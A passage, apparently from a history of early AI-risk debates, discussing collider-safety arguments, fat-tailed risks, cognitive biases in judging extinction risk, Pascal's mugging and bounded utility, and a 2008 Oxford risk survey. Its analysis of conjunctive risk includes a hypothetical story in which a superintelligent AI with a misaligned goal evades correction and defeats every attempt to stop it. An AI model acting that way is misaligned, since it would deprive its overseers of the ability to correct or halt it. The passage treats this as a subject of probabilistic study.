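The case for RHIC had a flaw too. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived, even in a universe where most planets don't, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion a year, but RHIC had by then been running for five years. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions that Frank Wilczek, one of the four reviewers, had used to rule out black holes. Even so, physicists went on quoting probabilities smaller than the chance that they had made a mistake. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who assessed the risk from CERN's Large Hadron Collider,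 spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰.

The weak point of the Oxford paper is P(X|not-A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admitted that people have very little idea what this chance is. They applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, using a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed. The risk is then acceptable only if P(X|not-A) is below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

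This seems too pessimistic. If an engineer makes a slip in proving that a bridge is safe, the bridge will usually stay up. Likewise, as Jaffe and colleagues had pointed out, a flaw in the reasoning about the Moon would not make strangelets any easier to produce. If readers of the imaginary review put the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk is about two in a billion. The formula is a good reason to distrust a very small number that rests on a single argument, but it doesn't show how much larger the true risk is.

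One remedy is to find several arguments that don't all fail together. Mangano and Steven Giddings did this for the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would keep an electric charge. The Earth would then have trapped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, and it has come to no harm. If they did neither, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed very dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought the combined argument was significantly stronger than its parts, but still wanted further analysis before the collider ran.

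### Fat tails and precaution

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, found a deeper problem with pricing disasters while studying climate change. His result, published in 2009 after circulating in drafts, concerns *fat-tailed* risks, whose probability falls slowly as the damage increases. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing £1 billion, a 1 in 100 chance of losing £10 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £100 billion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds £100 million to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If the chance fell a hundredfold at each step instead, the total would be about £111 million.

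Weitzman argued that risks without precedent tend to have fat tails, because people have too few observations to be sure how quickly the probabilities fall as losses grow. A cost-benefit calculation then gives an infinite answer unless the analyst caps the worst possible loss, and the choice of cap largely determines how much to spend. Posner's $600 trillion was such a cap. Where Weitzman's result applies, an analyst can't safely ignore the most extreme outcomes just because they are the least likely. It doesn't apply to every unlikely disaster, since some tails are thin and some losses are limited.

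Insurers use a crude rule for dealing with the same uncertainty. Bostrom and Ćirković's book records a saying among reinsurers that "nothing is less than one on line", meaning that they always charge for at least a 1 per cent chance of a total loss, whatever their models show. The rule protects an insurer against a bad model, but it would be unworkable as a general policy. Applied to RHIC, it would have implied 60 million expected deaths.

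In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an action that might cause serious harm even if nobody has proved that it will. He argued that a strict version forbids every option, including doing nothing. If a regulator bans a new drug because it might kill patients, other patients may die for lack of it. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. But in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein supported extra protection against catastrophes, provided governments also considered what the protection would cost and what new risks it would create.

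Ord and colleagues faced a version of this objection, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They replied that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils but less well for RHIC, because physicists could describe how a collision might destroy the Earth, while nobody could describe how switching the machine off would. AI is a harder case, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky both thought that a superintelligence might kill everyone and that it might save everyone from nanotechnology. Someone who wants to be cautious about AI has to compare the danger of building a superintelligence with the danger of facing nanotechnology without one.

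Precautions also cost money, and there are many possible disasters to guard against. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2014) showed that a society may be right not to prevent all of them, even if preventing each one would be worthwhile on its own. For example, no country could afford twelve precautions that each cost a tenth of national income.

### A danger with no cosmic rays

The physicists' best evidence has no equivalent for AI. Collisions similar to those at RHIC have happened in nature for billions of years, but nobody has observed the results of superintelligent machines being built on a large number of planets. There is also no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of a disaster without large trials to support them, and argues that the difference is one of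 degree. Decision-makers do often have to rely on rough expert judgement, since doing nothing is also a choice. But the *Challenger* engineers had at least seen damaged seals from earlier flights, and someone estimating the risk from superintelligence in 2008 had no comparable evidence.

The Oxford formula still applies to AI, and it gives reason to be less confident in either direction. Suppose a critic has an argument that the risk from AI is one in a billion, and a pessimist has an argument that disaster is 99.9 per cent certain. Each allows a 20 per cent chance that their argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 10 per cent if it were. The critic's estimate rises to 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1), and the pessimist's falls to about 82 per cent (0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.1). But the critic's 2 per cent comes almost entirely from the 20 and 10 per cent figures, which nobody has measured, so the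 complaint that Posner invented his inputs applies even more strongly to AI.

Kent advised deciding beforehand how much risk is acceptable and consulting experts with no stake in the answer. This advice doesn't depend on having a good estimate of the risk. The Singularity Institute did not meet that standard in 2004, when Yudkowsky was both judging the danger of AI and hoping to build it himself.

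## Cognitive biases and the charge of absurdity, 2006 to 2008

Estimates of the risk from AI depended on human judgement. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, argued that people misjudge such risks in ways that psychologists had already measured. He used the chapter, a companion to the one on AI, partly to explain why so few people were trying to prevent human extinction.

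Some critics dismissed ideas about superintelligence quickly. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker said he saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He listed domed cities, jet-pack commuting and other futures from his childhood that never arrived, in a passage quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012). IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* repeated the nickname "the rapture of the geeks". According to First Things' *Singularity Watch* (2008), an IEEE Spectrum writer explained that a mere journalist could reject Kurzweil's claim that some people now alive will live indefinitely "because we all know it's wrong." These critics were mocking hopes of immortality more than fears of AI, but both depend on machines far more capable than any that existed.

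### Availability and good stories

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut called the *availability heuristic*. In a 1978 study, people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which actually killed about sixteen times as many. Other researchers then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that the errors closely followed the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. Yudkowsky concluded that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has seen it happen. He compared them to people on flood plains, who refuse even heavily subsidised insurance because they can't imagine a flood much worse than the last one.

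The same heuristic could make people overestimate the risk from AI, because most people have seen a film in which machines attack humanity. The 1978 study also found that people greatly overestimate rare causes of death.

Bostrom had suggested a more specific error, *good-story bias*. If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will give too much probability to disasters that make a good story. Heroes fighting off robot warriors make a better story than the sudden death of everybody. On this view, people worry too much about robot armies and too little about a machine that wins before anyone can fight back. Bostrom thought that correcting for the bias would "possibly" also raise the estimate of total risk. He cited one study suggesting that the public estimates risks fairly rationally, and he warned that even firm evidence about personal risks might not carry over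 to existential ones.

### Hindsight

Once people know how something turned out, they think they could have predicted it. In a 1995 experiment based on a real lawsuit, Kamin and Rachlinski described a city that had decided not to pay someone to watch a drawbridge, which could block the river and cause a flood. They told people to call the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76 per cent thought no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57 per cent called the city negligent. Warning a third group about hindsight made no difference, and 56 per cent of them called the city negligent.

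Yudkowsky thought this bias makes people complacent, because anyone who believes past disasters were easy to foresee will expect to foresee the next one. The bias also leads people to prepare for a repeat of the last disaster, as when American regulators banned box-cutters from aircraft after the attacks of September 2001. This is a good argument for preparing for surprises, but it applies to engineered diseases and financial crashes as much as to AI.

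### The drowning birds

Desvousges and colleagues asked people in 1993 how much extra tax they would pay to put nets over oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. One group heard that 2,000 birds died each year and offered $80 on average. Groups that heard 20,000 and 200,000 offered averages of $78 and $88, respectively. The third group would have offered $8,000 at the first group's rate of four cents a bird.

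The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and decide how much to pay based on that picture, however many birds are at stake. Another is that they have a certain amount to spend on the environment and offer it to any environmental cause. If so, the answers reflect a budget more than a failure to grasp the numbers. But Yudkowsky also cited a study about human deaths, in which people were willing to pay $3.78 to remove a small risk from drinking water and only $15.23 to remove one 600 times as large.

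These studies support Bostrom's complaint that people give extinction too little attention for its size. Nobody can feel six billion times the grief they feel at one funeral, so people have to calculate the scale instead. But this error concerns how bad a disaster would be, and someone who fully corrected it could still think an AI disaster very unlikely.

### Overconfidence

Alpert and Raiffa asked people to estimate quantities such as total American egg production. They were to give a range for each that they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer. Out of 1,000 answers, about 20 should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In a second experiment, training reduced the misses only from 34 to 19 per cent.

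Experts can do just as badly. Seven geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50 per cent chance of containing the actual height, but none of the ranges did. In another study, when people put the odds that their answers were correct at a million to one or higher, only 90 per cent of those answers were correct.

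Yudkowsky assured readers that the main results in this field were robust, but he had much more evidence for some than for others. He could cite a review of 34 experiments by 23 researchers as evidence of overconfidence. He also mentioned an exception, in which 24 people choosing between two job offers were only 66 per cent sure which they would take, yet 23 of them took the offer they had predicted.

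Anyone who calls an AI disaster impossible is overconfident, and so is anyone who is sure it will happen. Yudkowsky had once given a 90 per cent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. By 2006 he thought this was "complete gibberish". He had also once felt no anxiety about AI because he expected such large benefits from it. Finucane and colleagues had found the same pattern in experiments on technologies such as nuclear power. Information that made the benefits seem greater also made people think the risks were smaller, though it gave them no reason to.

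Published estimates can distort judgement. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries. People typically answered 25 after seeing the wheel stop at 10 and 45 after seeing it stop at 65, although they had watched it spin. If a random number can shift people's estimates, a philosopher's guess of 25 per cent for existential disaster probably can too.

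### Judging a claim by how absurd it sounds

In September 2007 Yudkowsky addressed the objection "That's absurd!" in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. He accepted that a sense of absurdity is usually a good guide. A story in which an egg unscrambles itself, for example, is probably false. He thought it becomes a bias when people let it overrule better evidence. Someone who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation, however odd it sounds for an object to fall upwards. The sense of absurdity also fails when the world has changed too much for everyday expectations to apply, and he thought fifty years was usually long enough for that. In 1913 the inventor Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge partly for claiming that the human voice could be sent across the Atlantic "before many years", which his accusers called absurd.

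Yudkowsky claimed that, over the last few centuries, people who called forecasts absurd would have done better to say "I don't know". A commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that Yudkowsky was counting only absurd things that had come true, and recalled a list of forecasts from 1900 of which perhaps half were right or nearly right. Pinker's list of jet packs and domed cities has the opposite fault, since he chose only forecasts that had failed. Testing how reliable the feeling of absurdity is would require collecting the forecasts that sounded absurd at the time and counting how many came true.

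Another comment gave a better reason for caution. Suppose one person gives ten absurd-sounding forecasts a 1 per cent chance each, another gives them 10 per cent each, and one of the ten comes true. The first person gave 1.1 times as much probability as the second to each of the nine failures, or about 2.4 times as much to all nine together. But they gave only a tenth as much to the success, so overall they did about four times worse.

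In a follow-up post on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky suggested that people expect too ordinary a future because history looks to them like a series of changes from strange conditions to normal ones. He also thought they imagine one or two changes at a time, when the real future will contain many. A commenter pointed out that it can be right to bet against each strange forecast but wrong to bet that they will all fail. If a hundred forecasts each have a 5 per cent chance, about five will come true, but nobody knows which. So although the future will contain something absurd, this is very little reason to believe any particular absurd claim, including one about AI.

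Some people may even find boldness persuasive. The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, complained that the Singularity's "bold incredibility pushes aside incredulity".

### Too many details

Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller. That option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The error is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Professional forecasters made it too. One group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Washington and Moscow, and another estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave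 the higher probability.

In *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, Loosemore (2006) argued that people asked about Linda may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. That reading is natural, but it doesn't explain the results of a betting game with a die that had four green faces and two red. People could win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up, and 65 per cent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without its first green, even though the shorter sequence turns up whenever the longer one does.

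This gives critics a serious objection to stories about AI. A typical one has at least five steps:

1. Somebody builds an AI as capable as a person.
2. It improves itself until it is far more capable.
3. Its goal leaves out most of what people care about.
4. Nobody discovers this in time to correct it.
5. It defeats every attempt to stop it.

If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the figure is about 3 per cent. So a reader can find every step likely and still be right to think the whole story unlikely. But 3 per cent is more than the 1 per cent that Bostrom thought would deserve serious attention, so the objection works better against people who are sure of disaster than against those who want to prepare for it.

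Yudkowsky used the objection himself in May 2006, when he complained on SL4 that Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* contained "far, far too many details to be true". He admitted that he ought to show a particular detail was wrong, since otherwise the complaint would apply equally to a physics textbook. In *Burdensome Details* (2007), he advised readers to ask how anyone knows each detail. For instance, someone who predicts a nanotechnological war that starts when China breaks a treaty has to explain why it will be China.

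### Many routes to one outcome

The usual reply is that a catastrophe could happen in other ways. People could lose control by slowly becoming dependent on machines, as Kaczynski described, or die out because they could no longer afford what they need to live, as Moravec feared. If the five-step story has a 3 per cent chance and each of these has 10 per cent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 21 per cent. Yudkowsky noted that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen, and to overestimate the chance that a long series of events will all happen.

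The 21 per cent figure assumes that the routes are independent, but they aren't, because all three need very capable machines. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that anyone builds those machines, no number of routes can raise the total above 50 per cent. The reply also gives no reason to think that any route is likely, and anyone can lengthen a list of routes as easily as a list of steps.

Multiplying steps has a further problem, which Yudkowsky later named the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and so put his overall chance at about 2 per cent. After Trump had cleared four, the same method gave him 25 per cent, while prediction markets gave him 74. Each success was evidence that Silver had misjudged him, so the later hurdles should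 have looked easier. The steps in the AI story are connected too. If the first two happen, people face a machine far more capable than they are, and the last step becomes much more likely. If the first two steps have a 50 per cent chance each and the other three have 80, the chance of all five is about 13 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if every step has a 50 per cent chance.

Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of reviving frozen bodies a ridiculous example. Kaufman answered that his probabilities already took the earlier steps into account, and he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in a forecasting tournament recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. One surprising election shows how easily the later probabilities can come out too low, but it doesn't show that those forecasters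 were wrong to use the method.

Reassuring stories can also have too many details. If safety requires five things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of safety is only 33 per cent. But if any one of five independent safeguards would be enough, and each fails 20 per cent of the time, all five fail only once in 3,125 cases. Critics and pessimists therefore have to argue about which things must go right together and which would be enough alone, rather than just count steps.

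### What a critic's bias proves

People often ask why, if the danger is real, so few others are worried. Yudkowsky answered by citing an experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room. When people were alone, 75 per cent left to report it. When they sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent did. People may look calm while they check whether anyone else is alarmed, so their calm is poor evidence that there is no danger.

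Showing that an expert is biased towards dismissing dangers isn't evidence that a danger is real. Suppose a reader gives an AI disaster a 10 per cent chance and then hears an expert dismiss it. If experts dismiss 30 per cent of real dangers and 90 per cent of imaginary ones, the reader should lower the estimate to about 4 per cent. If a psychologist then shows that this expert is biased and would dismiss 90 per cent of both, the dismissal is no longer evidence either way, and the estimate should return to 10 per cent. It shouldn't rise above that, because the reader has learned about the expert and nothing about AI.

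Critics can also attribute their opponents' views to bias, for example by suggesting that believers in the Singularity are afraid of death. Hanson observed in January 2007, in a passage quoted by Econlib, that each side in a controversy offers theories about the other's biases, and that people are not critical enough of these theories. Knowing about biases may make this worse. Taber and Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, and found that those who knew more about politics were more likely to accept the arguments they agreed with and criticize the rest.

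Yudkowsky gave much the same warning at the end of his chapter, advising anyone who suspects an opponent of bias to show first that the opponent has the facts wrong. He had the impression that the journalist Joel Garreau, who had reported on Joy's essay in 2000, considered a slow rise in machine intelligence a more mature idea than a sudden one. Yudkowsky replied that how steep the rise would be was a technical question that "no amount of psychologizing" could answer.

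## Pascal's mugging, 2007: do tiny probabilities prove too much?

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, posted on Overcoming Bias in October 2007, describes a case in which calculating expected losses seems to give a ridiculous answer. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but the number is so large that even a minute chance that he is telling the truth makes the expected loss from refusing far greater than five dollars.

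The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that people should bet that God exists, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any earthly loss. A common reply is that there might also be a god who rewards only atheists, and the two infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky used a finite number because finite amounts cancel only if they are exactly equal.

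One arrow means raising to a power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, the result is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The mugger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, has four arrows but takes only six characters to write.

### Why the probability doesn't shrink fast enough

Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that judges hypotheses by *Solomonoff induction*, a formal version of the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. This method halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it, so a hypothesis that needs 20 bits starts at about 1 in a million. The penalty grows quickly with the program's length, but even a very short program can produce an enormous number.

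Suppose a stranger's claim that he can save ten lives by magic has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Suppose also that each "10 to the power of" he adds in front of the number of lives makes the claim ten bits longer, which divides its probability by about a thousand.

| Lives promised | Probability | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²³ |
| 10¹⁰ (ten billion) | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1 followed by ten billion zeros | 10⁻³⁰ | 1 followed by 9,999,999,970 zeros |

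The first two offers are worthless, but the third is worth more than everything else anyone could do with five dollars, even though its probability is a million times smaller than the first's.

The problem arises even without a mugger, because an AI that weighs every hypothesis will consider such possibilities on its own. Some will favour paying and others refusing. Suppose the simplest hypothesis adds 1 to the value of paying, the next subtracts 10, the next adds 100 and the next subtracts 1,000. The running totals are 1, −9, 91 and −909. If the pattern continues, they never converge, so the AI has no expected value to maximise.

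Yudkowsky had discussed a version of the problem with three friends in 2006 and still had no solution. He wrote that he would sooner question his "grasp of 'rationality'" than pay, but he couldn't say which rule the mugger's argument broke. A person can refuse to pay without knowing the answer, but an AI will follow the calculation unless its designers have found out what is wrong with it.

Several commenters thought the possibilities cancel out, since the stranger might just as well kill the people if he *does* get the money. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would calculate both probabilities rather than assume they were equal, and that any difference between them, multiplied by such a huge number, would determine its choice. This seems right, since the threat is probably some evidence, though very weak, about what the stranger will do.

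Another commenter thought a threat becomes less credible as it gets bigger. That is true of threats people make, because anyone can invent a large number. But Yudkowsky pointed out that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't dismiss the possibility just because it would kill so many people.

### Hanson's penalty

Hanson suggested in the comments that whether many people are hurt has little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to do, and Yudkowsky greeted the idea with "Aha!" In a world of a million people, at most one can have sole power over everyone's life, so anyone who seems to have that power should start by dividing the probability that they do by a million. A threat to a million people is then worth about as much attention as a threat to one. The same division works for a threat to 3↑↑↑↑3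 people.

The penalty has an independent justification, so it is better than a rule invented just to defeat the mugger. But it works by counting people, and one commenter had the mugger threaten an even larger number of pigs instead. You know you aren't a pig, so the number of pigs doesn't make it any less likely that you are the one with the power. *tactics against antipascal mugging* similarly objects that the penalty does nothing if the mugger threatens one person with enormously intense suffering.

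In 2013 Yudkowsky described another drawback in *Pascal's Muggle*. The stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). When his victim refuses, he tears a burning hole in the sky to prove his powers. The victim still refuses, because no experience could give a human brain enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. Later a colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. The victim rejects these too, because they imply that humanity's descendants could number a googolplex.

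The penalty also applies to Bostrom's argument about the stars. Yudkowsky supposed that the about 100 billion people who have lived on Earth are responsible for a future of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and he put the starting probability of being one of them at around 10⁻⁶⁸. But he argued that this is only about 226 bits of improbability, and that the eyes send the brain something like a million bits a second. Ordinary observation could therefore be enough to convince people that they are in this position.

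Under this version of the penalty, the strength of the evidence determines how seriously to take an offer. If what the stranger shows you is a million times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying, you should treat him as offering about a million lives, whether he promises a googol or a googolplex. Yudkowsky found this an odd way to think but had no better proposal.

### Limits on how much anything can matter

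The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the trouble is much more general than one strange threat. He considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with what it has seen. He also assumed that the agent's utility function is computable, which means that a program could work out how good each outcome is. Its expected utilities then settle on definite figures only if the utility function is *bounded*, so that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. In outline, the proof runs:

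1. List all computer programs in order, and take the largest number that any of the first *n* produces. As *n* grows, this number overtakes every computable function again and again.
2. The agent's probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function.
3. So for infinitely many hypotheses, the utility at stake is larger than the probability is small. Each of them adds or subtracts at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't settle.

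This is worse than losing five dollars. A comment in *tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that you can always just pay the mugger, but you can't use an expected value that doesn't exist to decide what to do.

In a sequel, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), he listed possible ways to avoid the problem, such as having the agent consider fewer hypotheses or giving it a utility function that no program can compute. He thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest.

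One bounded way to value saving N lives is N ÷ (N + 10 billion). Ten billion lives are then worth 0.5, and no number of lives is worth more than 1. If the mugger has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of being honest, his offer is worth at most 10⁻³⁰. At $5,000 a life, five dollars spent on mosquito nets saves about a thousandth of a life, which is worth about 10⁻¹³. The nets are therefore worth far more than the offer, however large a number the mugger names.

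The same formula has strange results for large numbers, though. Saving a trillion lives for certain is worth 0.9901, while a 99 per cent chance of saving any larger number, even 3↑↑↑↑3, is worth less than 0.99. An agent that follows the formula will therefore turn down almost unlimited benefits to avoid a 1 per cent risk. It will also value a future of 10³⁸ lives only slightly more than one of a trillion, so anyone who uses the formula to answer the mugger has to give up much of Bostrom's case for putting the distant future first.

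Neel Krishnaswami, another commenter, defended this kind of formula by pointing out that it ranks all outcomes in the same order as the number of lives does. That is true when the outcomes are certain, but the formula changes the ranking of gambles, and the mugging is a gamble. Yudkowsky was unsympathetic to limits for a different reason. When someone remarked that killing 3↑↑↑↑↑3 puppies doesn't feel much worse than killing 3↑↑↑↑3, he awarded a mock prize for scope insensitivity, the mistake people had made about the drowning birds.

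Bounding utility may not even guarantee that there is a best thing to do. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example of a utility function for which an ideal AI should eventually take a certain action, but waiting one more step is always better. Imagine a button that gives the AI a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first presses it on day t, and 0 if it never does. The utility never exceeds 1, but waiting another day always increases it, so there is no best day to press the button.

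### Ignoring small probabilities

The obvious response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post, argues that there may be a principled reason to do so, because very small probabilities violate an assumption behind expected utility theory, although it describes the choice of threshold as still a bit arbitrary.

Whether a threshold excludes a risk also depends on how the risk is divided up. Suppose a government ignores any chance below 1 in a million. It would still count a factory's 1 in 100,000 chance of poisoning a city. But if the owners replace the factory with twenty small workshops, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of doing the same, the government ignores all twenty, although the total danger hasn't changed.

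People in some professions already take great care over risks near this size. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that a given building may suffer a disaster only about once in a million years, and that such disasters are this rare because engineers worked to prevent them. Pilots practise for emergencies that most of them will never meet, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging.

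### Bostrom's wallet and the debate on fanaticism

Bostrom presented the problem to academic philosophers in a dialogue also called *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009). The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he offers Pascal a deal for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will reward him by magic at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, for an expected gain of about 100 days. Pascal hands over the wallet, which is worth only one happy day to him.

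Bostrom's Pascal makes an avoidable mistake by naming his probability before he hears the final offer and then sticking to it. Yudkowsky objected in *Pascal's Muggle* that a payoff of 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸, is much too small to cause the problem he had in mind, because he was willing to put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸. The complexity rule fails to offset the promised payoff only if the payoff grows at least as fast as an exponential of an exponential.

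Philosophers now call a theory *fanatical* if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough good to a certain but modest one. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, showed how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. They imagined someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting them is about 1 in 5 billion trillion, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

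Anyone who dislikes this ending can refuse one of the trades, but that means turning down a vastly greater benefit because its probability is very slightly lower. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the last but the final one isn't better than the first, which resembles the circular preferences Omohundro warned about.

Hayden Wilkinson argued in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that people should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. With a bounded utility function like the one above, the value of saving a life depends on how many good lives there have been already. Someone choosing between two charities might then need to find out how happy people were in an ancient civilisation, though neither charity can affect them. That is hard to accept, but so is taking the devil's last trade. These arguments show that the mugging alone doesn't refute expected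 value, since every rival also has implausible implications. Whether anyone should pay a mugger still depends on how probable his story is.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the story more probable by leaving out the magic. Its mugger asks for a pint in a quiet pub, and relies only on plausible claims about the long-term future and on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. This is much closer to arguments that people make about human extinction.

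### Did the case about AI depend on tiny probabilities?

Critics often say that worrying about AI is a case of Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky came to regret inventing the term, because people applied it to any appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability was low. He is right that high stakes don't make a disaster unlikely. But writers about AI have used three different arguments, and the mugging threatens them to different degrees:

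- **A tiny chance of affecting vast stakes.** The chance of success may be 1 in a quadrillion, but 10³⁸ lives are at stake, so the expected value is enormous.
- **A substantial chance of disaster.** The probability is several per cent, and that is enough to justify action even if only people now alive count.
- **A low first estimate that is worth checking.** The risk seems unlikely, but finding out more costs little compared with what might be at stake.

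Only the first argument has the same structure as the mugging, and the early writers seldom relied on it. Good and Yudkowsky both thought superintelligent machines were likely, and Bostrom's figures for existential disaster were 25 per cent and, as a fallback, 1 per cent, neither of them tiny. The argument from tiny chances became more prominent later, when people tried to work out how much good a small donation would do.

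The journalist Dylan Matthews attacked that later argument. He objected that people would have to distinguish a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of success from a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance to want to reduce existential risk, and that nobody can do this. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* argues that he gave no reason to put the chance of useful safety research below even 1 in 100.

Matthews and his critic were partly talking about different things, because research can be useful without preventing a catastrophe. One person's chance of preventing a disaster can be tiny even when the chance of the disaster is large. Beckstead accepted that his argument for shaping the far future requires people to settle for a tiny chance of success. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* suggests that voters are in much the same position, since one vote hardly ever decides an election.

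An individual's chance of preventing extinction is small here because many people share the work. Suppose 10,000 researchers could together lower the risk of extinction from 5 to 4 per cent. On average, each would lower it by one in a million, which equals 6,700 expected lives saved among the 6.7 billion people alive in 2008. That figure is large even without counting future generations. But it depends on the group being able to lower the risk by one percentage point, and nobody in 2008 had good evidence that it could.

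### The Oxford survey of 2008

Some estimates of the risk came from a conference on global catastrophic risks that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in July 2008. The organisers asked participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
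|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

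The participants evidently thought of AI as unlike the other dangers. They considered an engineered pandemic five times as likely to kill a billion people as to kill everyone, but they gave the two outcomes the same probability for AI. This suggests that they expected an AI able to kill a billion people to kill everyone.

A 5 per cent chance by 2100 is about 1 in 1,800 a year, more than 5,000 times the figure Posner had used for the collider. So the respondents were not thinking of probabilities as tiny as those in Pascal's mugging, though their estimates may have been wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", and did not report how many people had answered. They left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero. If half the participants had left the AI question blank, and all of them meant zero, the true median would have been close to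 zero.

People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also more likely than most to worry about them, and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. According to the Oxford Martin School's notice (2008), the conference involved leading experts on different catastrophic risks, with topics from nuclear terrorism to supernovae. An expert on supernovae has no special knowledge of AI. The survey is good evidence that a 5 per cent risk was a respectable opinion among those attending, but it does little to establish that the risk was 5 per cent.

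### Shulman's advice to find out more

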